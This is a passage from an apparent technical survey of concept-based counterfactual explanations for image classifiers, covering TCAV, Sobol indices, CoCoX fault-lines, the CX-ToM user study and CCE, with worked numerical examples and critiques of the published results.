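Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check for vectors fitted on a separate image collection. The check needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept images from those of the task images. The more easily the classifier separates the two, the less the vectors should be trusted. On the synthetic drawings, the resulting measure correlated with the actual error at above 0.9.

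### The TCAV score

Once a vector is reliable, the remaining test is whether the class score depends on it. TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures what happens to the score after a tiny step along the vector. Let hₖ be the head's score for class k and v a concept vector of length 1. The sensitivity of the score to the concept, for an image with activations z, is

Sₖ(z) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(z + εv) − hₖ(z)] / ε = ∇hₖ(z) · v.

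The second equality holds because the step changes channel i by εvᵢ, which changes the score by about εvᵢ ∂hₖ/∂zᵢ. Adding these changes over all channels and dividing by ε gives the dot product of the gradient and the vector.

The TCAV score is the share of images of class k for which Sₖ is positive. If the sensitivities of five zebra photographs to "stripes" are 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and −3, the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. A TCAV score near 1 means more stripes would raise the zebra score in almost every image, a score near 0 means they would lower it, and 0.5 indicates no consistent influence.

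Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They refit the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negative examples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

The test has three weaknesses. It varies the negative examples but keeps the same concept images, so if every picture of stripes was taken in bright light, all 500 vectors contain the same error. With so many runs, even a tiny deviation of the mean score from 0.5 can be statistically significant. If the head is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so each vector gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, and the average is only the fraction of vectors with a positive directional derivative.

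Errors in a concept vector also affect its TCAV score. On the synthetic birds, the network had to use the part that defined each class, so the score should have been as far from 0.5 as possible. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, Pahde and colleagues obtained this result with pattern-based vectors but not with vectors from linear classifiers. For ResNet18, every method gave the correct result.

### Measuring the size of the influence

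TCAV counts only signs, so a concept that raises every zebra score by 0.01 gets the same result as one that raises every score by 5. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They stamped a letter in a coloured square on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures and trained one network on each version. They then tested the networks on wrongly stamped pictures to see whether each relied on the object or the letter. For all the networks trained with letters, TCAV gave high scores to both, even where accuracy showed that one mattered far more. In Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, TCAV's scores had closely matched the truth, so signs are sometimes enough, but a user can't tell in advance when they will be.

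Visual-TCAV estimates the size of the influence in one image:

1. Compute the concept vector as a difference of means and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
2. Add up the image's feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero. The result shows where the concept appears. Rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, using the values typical of the positive and negative examples.
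3. Apply integrated gradients between all-zero activations and the real ones, to divide the class score among the individual activations.
4. Keep the positive shares, rescale them, weight them by the channel weights and by the concept's map, and add them up.

When a network (ResNet50V2 or similar) classified a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian, the method attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to "spotted". On the stamped pictures, its attributions tracked how much the networks relied on objects and letters. However, the fourth step discards evidence against the class, and a counterfactual may need that evidence. The attributions for overlapping concepts such as "car" and "wheel" also can't be added together, so they don't show whether the list of concepts is complete.

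Fel and colleagues had a different objection to TCAV. Gradients in neural networks are noisy, and the noise grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. For CRAFT they used Sobol indices, a tool from the study of complex simulations. The method weakens or removes an image's concepts at random many times, runs the head on each version and divides the variance of the output Y among the concepts. The total Sobol index of concept i is

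Sᵢᵀ = E[Var(Y | all concepts except i)] / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is fixed.

Suppose the score is 4 if an image contains both stripes and hooves and 0 otherwise, and each concept is switched on or off with equal probability. The score is 4 in a quarter of the cases, so its variance is 3. Switching stripes on or off gives a variance of 4 when hooves are on and 0 when they are off. The average of these two variances is 2, and dividing it by the overall variance of 3 gives a total index of 2/3 for stripes. The index for hooves is the same by symmetry.

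*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) derives how these numbers are related. Each concept and each combination of concepts has its own index, and the indices add up to 1. In the example, stripes alone, hooves alone and their interaction each have an index of 1/3. A concept's total index is the sum of its own index and those of all combinations that include it. The interaction therefore counts towards both concepts' totals, which are 2/3 each and add up to 4/3.

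A derivative taken at an image without hooves would be zero for stripes, so TCAV would miss the dependence. The Sobol index detects the dependence because it is computed over the whole range of concept combinations. Partly for this reason, Bhusal and colleagues also chose it over TCAV for FACE. But the index has no sign, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether to add or remove a concept. It also depends on how the concepts vary, and random combinations can produce activations that no real image has.

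### Concept insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion curves test a whole ranking of concepts. The insertion test starts with an empty image, reveals the concepts' regions from most to least important, and records the classifier's performance after each step. The deletion test starts with the full image and masks the regions in the same order. The area under each curve summarises the result. A good ranking produces a high insertion area, because the first few concepts suffice for the prediction, and a low deletion area.

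With three concepts, accuracy might rise from 0 to 60%, then 70%, then 80% when the most important concept is added first. In the reverse order, it might rise from 0 to 10%, then 20%, then 80%. The areas under the two curves are 0.57 and 0.23, even though the curves start and end at the same points.

Elisha and colleagues computed these areas for 1,000 images from 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, along with two further measures.

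| Measure | ConEx | MCD | ACE | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | 51.20 | 48.16 | 44.89 | 43.74 |
| Concept deletion (lower is better) | 8.74 | 9.56 | 10.82 | 11.28 |
| Vector–concept match (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Concept–class match (higher is better) | 28.01 | 20.22 | 23.04 | 21.38 |

ConEx also led on the other four networks. On the transformer ViT-Base, its insertion area was 35.33, compared with 33.23 for MCD and 30.97 for ACE.

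The insertion and deletion results are the stronger evidence, because the last two measures come from the ConEx paper itself. Vector–concept match is the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the activations of held-out segments that show the concept, so it favors vectors built by averaging such segments. Concept–class match is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient of the class score. It resembles TCAV but uses the angle rather than just the sign.

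Insertion and deletion tests evaluate the concepts and their ranking together. On ResNet-50, ACE had to use one TCAV ranking for a whole class, while ConEx could rank the concepts of each image separately. The tests also hide parts of the image, which can itself push a convolutional network towards unrelated classes. Elisha and colleagues repeated their comparisons with noise, blur and patches from other images in place of black, and the differences between methods varied by less than 2%. The differences are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one particular filling, though all the fillings still produce images unlike those the network learned from.

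### Why a correlated concept can have no effect

A concept that appears whenever the model predicts "zebra" may have no influence on the prediction. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show stripes, and the zebra score depends only on stripes. Grass appears in 90% of the striped pictures and 10% of the others. The correlation between grass and the prediction is then 0.8, but removing grass from the activations doesn't change the score, because the head's weight on grass is zero.

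If stripes s and grass g always occur together, observation alone cannot show how much each concept contributes to the score. The activations (s, g) are either (1, 1) or (0, 0), so heads that compute 2s, 2g and s + g give identical scores on every image. Removing the grass from an image with both lowers these scores by 0, 2 and 1 respectively.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved a general version of this. When an edit moves the activations in a direction along which the observed data do not vary, correlations, group differences and linear fits determine neither the size nor the sign of the edit's effect. The gradient of the head provides this information.

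They measured the consequences on sparse autoencoder features in four pairings of a language model and an autoencoder. For each feature, they predicted whether setting it to zero would raise or lower the model's score for the correct answer, then set it to zero to check. Among the features that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear fit of the score to the feature's activation was right in only 17% to 35%, partly because it used only the last word position and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere. In one example, removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Nobody has measured the size of the gap for image classifiers, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of input.

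TCAV uses the head's gradient, so its result depends on how the head uses the concept. However, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can mispredict the effect of removing a concept entirely. Suppose the zebra score equals the larger of two activations, 3 for stripes and 2.9 for a bristly mane. The sensitivity to stripes is 1, but removing them lowers the score by only 0.1, because the score then equals the mane activation. To be sure of the effect, one has to remove the concept from the activations and run the head on the result.

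### Concepts that matter because they are absent

In the experiment with stamped letters, zebra pictures had a "Z". The network trained on fully stamped pictures did not use the "Z" and classified any picture with neither a "C" nor a "T" as a zebra. It relied on the absence of two concepts that do not appear in correctly stamped zebra pictures.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary classifiers also use the absence of a concept as evidence. A neuron can represent an absence if it has a negative weight for one concept and a positive input from something else, so that it is active unless the concept is present. The researchers looked for such neurons in ImageNet classifiers. For each neuron in the last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. The patch came either from a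 random image or from the images that activated the neuron least.

| Network | Activation without a patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Random patches had little effect, while the least activating patches reduced the average activation by more than two thirds in VGG19 and by about five sixths in ResNet-50. These suppressing patches often showed closely related classes. For example, a neuron that supports "Border collie" may respond both to the breed's features and to the absence of Leonberger features.

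Deletion tests can't detect this dependence, because the picture contains nothing to delete. TCAV can, since a step towards "Leonberger snout" would lower the score for Border collie in most images and bring the TCAV score close to 0. But the concept has to be in the bank, and methods that search only Border collie images won't find it. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions for a class on images of other classes, where the suppressing concept is present and receives a negative value. For a counterfactual between two breeds, the candidate concepts should come from images of both, and the tests should add concepts as well as remove them.

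## Finding which concepts to add or remove

Explaining a particular prediction with a tested concept bank requires choosing the class the model should have predicted, then searching for a small set of concepts whose addition or removal changes the prediction to that class. With 20 candidate concepts, each either changed or left alone, there are about a million possible sets. Two earlier methods solved part of this problem without concepts, one by reversing a saliency map and the other by exchanging pieces of two images.

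### Negated gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a counterfactual map from Grad-CAM by changing one sign. The weight of channel k for the class score y becomes

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (−∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ),

and the rest of the calculation stays the same. The finished map now shows the positions that count against the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, much of the evidence against "cat" lies on the dog, so removing the dog should make the model more confident about the cat.

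In the toy network that detects stripes and dots, the weighted sums for "zebra" at the four positions were 3, 1, −3.75 and −1.25. The counterfactual map is therefore 0, 0, 3.75 and 1.25, which highlights the two dotted positions that the ordinary map left blank. Removing the dots there would raise the "zebra" score from −1 to 4.

Removing the dots might not flip the prediction, because the calculation ignores the "dog" score. If removing them raised that score even more, the prediction would stay the same. Using the gradient of the difference between the two scores would solve this problem, but the map could still only highlight things to remove, not the stronger stripes that the misclassified zebra needs.

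### Swapping cells between two images

Counterfactual Visual Explanations (CVE), a method that Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019, can add something to an image and checks for a flip. It requires a second picture, the distractor, which the classifier already assigns to the desired class. The method replaces cells of the original image's feature map with cells from the distractor's and looks for the fewest replacements that change the prediction. If A holds the activation vectors of the original image and A′ those of the distractor, the edited map is

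A* = (1 − a) ∘ A + a ∘ PA′.

Here a is 1 at each replaced position and 0 elsewhere, P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any cell can go to any position, and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The search finds the a with the fewest ones for which the head predicts the desired class.

On a 7 × 7 grid, any of 49 positions can receive any of 49 distractor cells, so there are 2,401 possible single swaps. A greedy search tries them all, keeps the one that helps the desired class most, and repeats until the prediction flips. Suppose the distractor for the toy network is a clear picture of a zebra with a cell of (4, 0). Replacing the dotted cell (0, 3) with this cell removes dots and adds stripes, which changes the contribution from −3.75 to 3 and raises the "zebra" score from −1 to 5.75.

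CVE doesn't need a concept bank, and each vector it inserts comes from a real picture. However, the explanation is a pair of highlighted squares, so like a saliency map it doesn't show which property made the difference. The explanation can also change with the choice of distractor, and the search can replace one bird's wing with another bird's head.

*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) deals with mismatched swaps by requiring both regions to show the same part, such as the head. It also searches several distractor images at once, which gives explanations with fewer replacements. On three datasets of closely related classes, its swaps were 27% more semantically consistent than those of a competing method, and the search was about ten times faster. The method also lists the parts and attributes that contributed most to the decision, so viewers get an explanation in words as well as image regions.

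### Fault-lines

CoCoX searches over concepts directly. Akula and colleagues took the term "fault-line" from cognitive psychology, where it refers to the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative. Positive fault-lines add concepts and negative ones remove them. For example, adding stripes changes the prediction from dog to thylacine, an extinct striped marsupial, and removing bumps changes it from toad to frog. Most changes in prediction require both adding and removing concepts.

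The search starts from two lists of concepts that TCAV found important, one for the predicted class and one for the alternative. It can remove only concepts on the first list and add only concepts on the second. This keeps the search small but rules out some useful explanations. Suppose dots lower the score for "zebra" without raising the score for "African hunting dog". They will be on neither list, so no fault-line can remove them, even if removing them would flip the prediction to "zebra".

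CoCoX then solves the following problem, which Akula and colleagues also use in CX-ToM:

minimise α D(δₚ, δₐ) + β‖δₚ‖₁ + λ‖δₐ‖₁.

The vector δₚ has an entry for each concept of the predicted class, where −1 removes the concept and 0 leaves it unchanged. The vector δₐ does the same for the alternative class, with 1 for adding a concept. The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of the entries, which are all 0, 1 or −1, so it counts the changed concepts. The weights β and λ are the penalties for each removal and each addition, so setting β larger than λ biases the search toward additions.

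The term D measures how far the edited activations A′ are from the desired prediction:

D = max{hₚ(A′) − hₐ(A′), −τ},

where hₚ and hₐ are the head's scores for the predicted and the alternative class. D is positive while the predicted class leads. It keeps falling after the flip until the alternative leads by the margin τ, and then it stays at −τ. With a margin of zero, the search could stop at a tie. With no lower limit, it would go on changing concepts long after the prediction had flipped.

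The edited activations are

A′ = A ∘ Vₚᵀδₚ ∘ Vₐᵀδₐ,

where A contains the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the rows of Vₚ and Vₐ are the concept vectors. Each product, such as Vₐᵀδₐ, adds up the vectors of the selected concepts. This gives one number per channel, by which the whole channel is to be multiplied. CoCoX thus rescales activations, unlike methods that add multiples of the concept vectors to them.

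Taken literally, this equation doesn't work. If the search adds no concepts, Vₐᵀδₐ is zero and so is the entire product. The toad without bumps would then reach the head as a set of blank activations, and so would any image left unchanged. Including a 1 in each factor avoids this:

A′ = A ∘ (1 + Vₚᵀδₚ) ∘ (1 + Vₐᵀδₐ).

With no changes, both factors equal 1 and the activations stay as they were.

### A worked example: from goat to sheep

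In one of Akula and colleagues' examples, the model classifies a photograph as a goat. The fault-line towards "sheep" adds wool and removes the horns and beard. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the terms of the objective interact.

Suppose the last layer has separate channels for horns, beard and wool, with activations of 3, 1 and 2. The goat's lead over the sheep is

horns + beard − wool + 2,

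where the final 2 represents the rest of the image. The lead is therefore 4. With the corrected formula and concept vectors of length 1, removing a concept multiplies its channel by 0 and adding one multiplies it by 2. Let α be 1, both prices 0.5 and the margin τ 1.

| Change | Goat's lead | D | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Remove beard | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Add wool | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
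| Remove horns | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove beard, add wool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove horns and beard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove horns, add wool | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove horns and beard, add wool | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The best choice is to remove the horns and add wool. The explanation is that the model predicted "goat" rather than "sheep" because the animal has horns and too little wool. The beard also counted towards "goat", but changing the prediction to "sheep" doesn't require removing it. Without the lower limit on D, the last row would total −0.5, and the search would remove the beard as well.

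The penalties for changing concepts have to suit the scale of the scores. If the penalty for each change were 2.5, removing only the horns would give the lowest total, 3.5, but the model would still predict "goat". The objective balances changing the prediction against making few changes, so it doesn't guarantee that the prediction will change. The user has to check the prediction and lower the penalties if necessary.

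Rescaling also limits what the search can add. If the wool activation were 0, doubling it would still give 0, so no fault-line could add wool. This can happen in practice because the ReLU in networks such as VGG-16 sets many activations to exactly zero. Adding a multiple of the wool vector would work whether or not the activation was 0.

### How the search works

Akula and colleagues solve the problem with projected FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. FISTA handles objectives that combine a smooth function with an L1 penalty. It works with continuous values, so in practice the entries have to be free to take values between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 0, during the search. Each round has four steps:

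1. Calculate how αD responds to each entry and move the entries a small step in the direction that lowers it.
2. Shrink each entry towards zero by the step size times its price. An entry that would cross zero becomes exactly zero.
3. Move any entry outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Extrapolate from the last two results to get the starting point for the next round, which speeds up the search.

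The second step keeps explanations short. In the goat example, each unit of added wool lowers D by 2. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the wool entry from 0 to 0.2, and shrinking then subtracts 0.05, leaving 0.15. If another concept lowered D by only 0.3 per unit, its entry would move to 0.03 and shrinking would return it to zero.

FISTA is guaranteed to find the best solution for convex objectives, where any local minimum is also a global one. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, so its objective may not be convex, and the search can miss the smallest set of concept changes. Rounding the entries to whole changes can also undo the flip in the prediction.

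When the lists are short, trying every combination is safer. Five concepts from each of two classes allow 1,024 combinations, and running the head on all of them would find the smallest set with certainty. For longer lists, it helps to undo each change in turn. If the prediction stays flipped, the change wasn't needed. A set that passes this check has no unnecessary changes, though a smaller set of other concepts may still exist.

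Akula and colleagues' optimisation took about 40 seconds per image on one graphics card. Fitting the concept vectors beforehand took about 15 hours, but this only has to be done once per model.

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes concept edits one step at a time without using the classifier's activations. It bases these edits on theoretical guarantees that they are optimal, and an existing image-editing model then applies them to the picture. The method can therefore be used on classifiers whose internals are inaccessible, but the result also depends on how well the image editor follows the instructions.

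### Choosing which fault-line to show

A photograph has a different fault-line for every alternative class, and a user can't study them all, so CX-ToM chooses the alternative based on what the user seems to misunderstand. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs. Suppose the model classifies a photograph as a woman. A comparison with "man" is useful for a user who doubts that the model can distinguish women from men. Akula and colleagues suggest "deer" for a user who doubts that it can recognise people at all.

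A small recurrent network tracks which classes the dialogue has covered and proposes the next one. The user sees the resulting fault-line and answers a question about the features the model relies on. The network receives a reward if the user answers correctly and a larger one if the dialogue is also short. Fifteen people provided the training interactions. With 80 classes there are 6,320 ordered pairs of predicted and alternative class, so these people are unlikely to have tried more than a small share.

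### The CX-ToM user study

The main study tested whether fault-lines help people predict how VGG-16 classifies images. Participants first studied 25 images with the model's predictions. Each group also saw one kind of explanation for these predictions, except for one group that saw none. Participants then predicted which class the model would assign to each of eight new images, without seeing its predictions or any explanations. The non-experts came from a university's psychology subject pool, and the experts had experience training image classifiers.

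Akula and colleagues call the resulting measure justified trust. The table shows it as a percentage, along with results from smaller studies of ResNet-50 and PACNet, the network with adaptive filters.

| Explanation | VGG-16, non-experts | VGG-16, experts | ResNet-50, non-experts | PACNet, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 28.1 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2 | 39.1 | 21.6 | 15.2 |
| TCAV | 49.7 | 55.1 | 42.2 | 40.1 |
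| CVE | 50.9 | 64.5 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| Fault-lines | 69.1 | 70.5 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Fault-lines chosen by CX-ToM | 72.1 | 74.5 | 58.3 | 54.8 |
| *People per group* | *12* | *5* | *4* | *4* |

Random guessing would score 6.6%, which corresponds to about 15 options per question. TCAV, which provides concepts without a counterfactual, and CVE, which provides a counterfactual without named concepts, both scored much higher than no explanation. Fault-lines, which combine the two ideas, scored higher than every other method for all three networks.

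These groups are small. Each non-expert group had twelve people answering eight questions, which gives 96 answers. If the scores are shares of correct answers and each answer is independent, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The non-experts' 19-point gain from TCAV to fault-lines is then unlikely to be chance. The further 3 points from CX-ToM's choice of class are about three answers, which is little evidence that the choice helps. Among the experts, fault-lines led CVE by 6 points, or two to three answers out of 40.

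The reported precision is also puzzling. A person who answers eight questions can only score a multiple of 12.5%, so a group with a mean of 72.1% must have a standard deviation of at least 5.3 points. The paper's table gives 1.1. Either justified trust is not the plain share of correct answers, or the error figures are not standard deviations. The paper also defines justified trust as the percentage of correctly classified images that participants expect the model to get right, plus the percentage of misclassified images that they expect it to get wrong. Under that definition, participants don't have to name a class, and a guessing rate of 6.6% doesn't fit.

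The manual filtering may also have biased the comparison. If participants in the other groups saw unfiltered explanations, part of the advantage comes from the person who did the filtering.

Participants may also have learned about the classes rather than the model. One fault-line changes a deerhound into a greyhound by removing "woolliness" and adding a black and white pattern. Someone who didn't know these breeds could use it to learn to tell them apart. If the model classifies most test images correctly, they could then predict its answers well from this knowledge alone, even if the model relied on something else entirely. Teaching people the classes is a legitimate use of counterfactuals, but it is different from explaining how the model recognises them. Goyal and colleagues found that people learned to distinguish bird species better with CVE explanations than with training examples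 alone, and *Making Heads or Tails* includes a similar experiment.

Non-experts also rated the fault-lines easier to understand, giving them 7.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 3.6 for TCAV and 4.2 for Grad-CAM. In a separate test with four people per group, participants saw explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate ResNet-50 for images that both networks had classified correctly. Those who saw CX-ToM's explanations identified the better network with an average confidence of 7.7, compared with 4.9 for TCAV and 2.6 for Grad-CAM.

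Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison of AlexNet and VGG-16 with 54 people. With a detailed variant of Grad-CAM, people also favoured the more accurate network, VGG-16, by an average of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. However, someone can recognise the better of two networks without knowing what either will do with a new picture.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

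Larger studies of saliency maps give a more mixed picture. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested 1,150 people with a design similar to CX-ToM's. Participants learned from images, the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted the model's answers to new images without seeing the explanations. If the explanations had been visible, a map that simply displayed the predicted class would have led to a perfect score without teaching anyone how the model works.

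The study also had a placebo control, which CX-ToM lacked. Besides a group that saw no explanations, one group saw a map of visually conspicuous areas, computed without the model. This tested whether any highlighted picture would improve performance, perhaps by making people look more carefully.

The three tasks each had two possible answers. In the first, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves that non-experts find hard to classify. The third used ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had misclassified. The usefulness score is the accuracy of people trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of those trained without them, averaged over three sessions.

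| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. By the third session, participants who had studied its maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. A map that highlights the snow makes it easy to see that the model relies on it. The gain was small for leaves, and none of the six saliency methods improved participants' predictions on ImageNet.

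The ImageNet result is the most relevant to the doubt about CX-ToM because the model misclassified half of the pictures, so recognising the true class didn't help participants predict its answer. They had to learn something about the model itself, and the maps didn't help them do that. Fault-lines have not yet been tested in a comparable way. Their much larger relative gain in the CX-ToM study can't resolve the doubt, because with two options and a baseline of about 60%, the usefulness score can't exceed 1.7.

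Colin and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict when an attribution map would be useful. The map's complexity and the difficulty of telling what it highlighted better predicted when it would fail. This favors concepts, which are meant to show directly what the model is using in an image. CRAFT's results in the same kind of test support this argument only partly, since it clearly beat Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves but may have made participants' predictions worse for foxes.

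Colin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with more discouraging results. Participants viewed artificial images and tried to identify the attributes that biased a classifier, which the researchers already knew. Neither the concept-based nor the counterfactual explanations tested helped people do better than they did without explanations. This task is closer to finding a shortcut than predicting a class is, and the known answer makes it clear which responses are correct. The result applies only to the explanations tested, which did not include fault-lines, but it makes large gains from small studies harder to accept without replication.

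High satisfaction ratings don't make up for this. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they had to pick the correct prediction for an image from four options, each shown with its explanation but without the class name. They were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred models with explanations, and would have switched to one without them only if it were at least 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

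*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, because such ratings vary greatly between people. It also objects that HIVE hid the activation values that prototype-based classifiers use, so participants couldn't follow the model's actual reasoning. The first objection also applies to CX-ToM's satisfaction scores, but it applies less to the four-way choice, which has a correct answer.

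A fault-line that people like and learn from may still be wrong about the model. The design used in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) could be adapted to test for this. Participants learn to predict a simulated AI's answers from highlighted graphs of measurements over time. The researchers fix in advance which time points determine each answer, then give different groups explanations that overlap with those points by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. In an equivalent test for fault-lines, some participants would see the true concepts and others would see plausible substitutes, such as hooves in place of horns. If both groups predicted the model equally well, any improvement in their predictions could not come from information about the model in the explanations.

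The kind of prediction also matters. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reviews two kinds. In forward simulation, someone predicts the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, someone sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output after a change to that input. CX-ToM tested forward simulation. Counterfactual simulation fits a fault-line better, because a fault-line describes the effect of a specific change. In the worked example, a participant who has learned that removing the horns and adding wool would change the model's output from "goat" to "sheep" could be asked to predict the output if only the horns are removed. The correct answer is "goat".

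Much of the recent work of this kind concerns language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models make predictions in two phases, to test whether explanations improve the predictions. Colin and colleagues had criticised earlier experiments in which the same people always worked without explanations first, because practice alone can improve the second result. They therefore assigned different people to each condition, as did Akula and colleagues.

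Language models are cheaper than human participants and could test thousands of fault-lines. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can predict a classifier's answers without using the explanation. For example, a model that recognises goats and sheep can often predict what a good classifier will answer without the fault-line. The test therefore needs a condition without explanations and enough images the classifier gets wrong.

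## Keeping the activation edit small and plausible

A fault-line changes a concept by a fixed amount or not at all. The search for fault-lines also doesn't check whether the picture already shows the concept. Conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), the method behind the zebra example, gives each concept a continuous score and limits that score to a range taken from real images. An engineer can then ask how much more striped the zebra would have to be, and whether any real photograph is that striped.

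### The concept bank and the objective

Abid and colleagues fit one linear support vector machine (SVM) per concept, usually to 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. An SVM is a linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The fit gives a vector cᵢ of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary, and a constant φᵢ. In an image with activations z, the concept's margin is

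dᵢ = cᵢ · z + φᵢ.

This is the distance from the boundary, with a positive sign on the side where the SVM detects the concept.

Some concepts have a much wider range of margins than others, so a step of length 1 could add very little of one concept and a lot of another. CCE therefore multiplies each concept's vector by Mᵢ, the largest margin for that concept in the data, so that adding one unit of the scaled vector raises the margin by Mᵢ. If the largest margin for "stripes" is 4, adding half a unit raises an image's stripes margin by 2.

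With a weight wᵢ for each concept, the search minimises

−log p(z + Σᵢ wᵢMᵢcᵢ) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂,

where p is the head's probability for the desired class. The first term is the cross-entropy. It is close to zero when the head is confident of the desired class and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The L1 penalty pushes small weights to zero, as in the search for fault-lines. The L2 penalty is the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is smaller when several concepts share a change. The standard settings are α = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

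### How far each concept may move

After the edit, the concept's margin is dᵢ + wᵢMᵢ. This shouldn't exceed the largest margin seen in the data, so

wᵢ ≤ (Mᵢ − dᵢ) / Mᵢ.

For "stripes" with a margin of −1 and a maximum of 4, the limit is (4 + 1)/4, or 1.25 units. The limit is greater than 1 because the image starts on the wrong side of the boundary.

If the margin is above a threshold κᵢ, normally zero, the upper bound is 0 instead. CCE then treats the concept as already present and doesn't let the search add it. Abid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a classifier that had learned to associate dogs with both water and beds. For a misclassified dog standing in water, a version without bounds suggested adding water. With the bounds, the score for water dropped.

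The lower bound follows from the same reasoning. Let mᵢ be the smallest margin in the data, which is normally negative. Removing the concept shouldn't take the margin below mᵢ, so

wᵢ ≥ (mᵢ − dᵢ) / Mᵢ.

If the SVM doesn't detect the concept, the lower bound is 0, because there is nothing to remove.

The formula printed in the paper divides by mᵢ rather than Mᵢ. Suppose "grass" has a margin of 3 in the zebra picture, with a maximum Mᵢ of 4 and a minimum mᵢ of −2. The derived lower bound is (−2 − 3)/4 = −1.25, and removing 1.25 units brings the margin down to −2. The printed formula gives (−2 − 3)/(−2) = +2.5. Since grass is present, its upper bound is 0, and no weight can be both at least 2.5 and at most 0. The printed formula would be correct if the vectors were scaled by the smallest margin, but the bank's vectors are all scaled by the largest.

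This is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiments, which produced many negative scores that the printed bound would rule out. Anyone who implements CCE from the paper should use the derived version and check that no lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Software may not report the problem. PyTorch's clamp function, for example, returns the upper bound when the lower bound exceeds it, so the weight for grass would stay at 0 and the search could never remove anything.

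With κᵢ = 0, each concept can move in only one direction. If the zebra's stripes are faint but visible, the SVM may give them a small positive margin, such as 0.5, and CCE then can't strengthen them. Abid and colleagues mention a looser setting, in which κᵢ is the average positive margin in the training samples. If that average is 2, the search can add up to (4 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.88, units of stripes.

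### A worked search

Suppose the SVM misses the zebra's stripes, giving them a margin of −1 as above. The class margin, which is the zebra score minus the dog score, is −1.5, and each unit of stripes raises it by 2. Adding just over 0.75 units therefore flips the prediction, well below the limit of 1.25. At 0.75 units, the stripes margin is 2, half the largest value in the data. Adding grass would also raise the class margin, by 1 per unit, but grass is already present.

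CCE finds the weights by projected gradient descent, which repeats four steps until the weights settle:

1. Add the weighted concept vectors to the activations and run the head.
2. Calculate the objective and how it responds to each weight.
3. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. The step size is 0.01, and a momentum of 0.9 carries over most of the previous step.
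4. Project any weight outside its bounds to the nearest bound.

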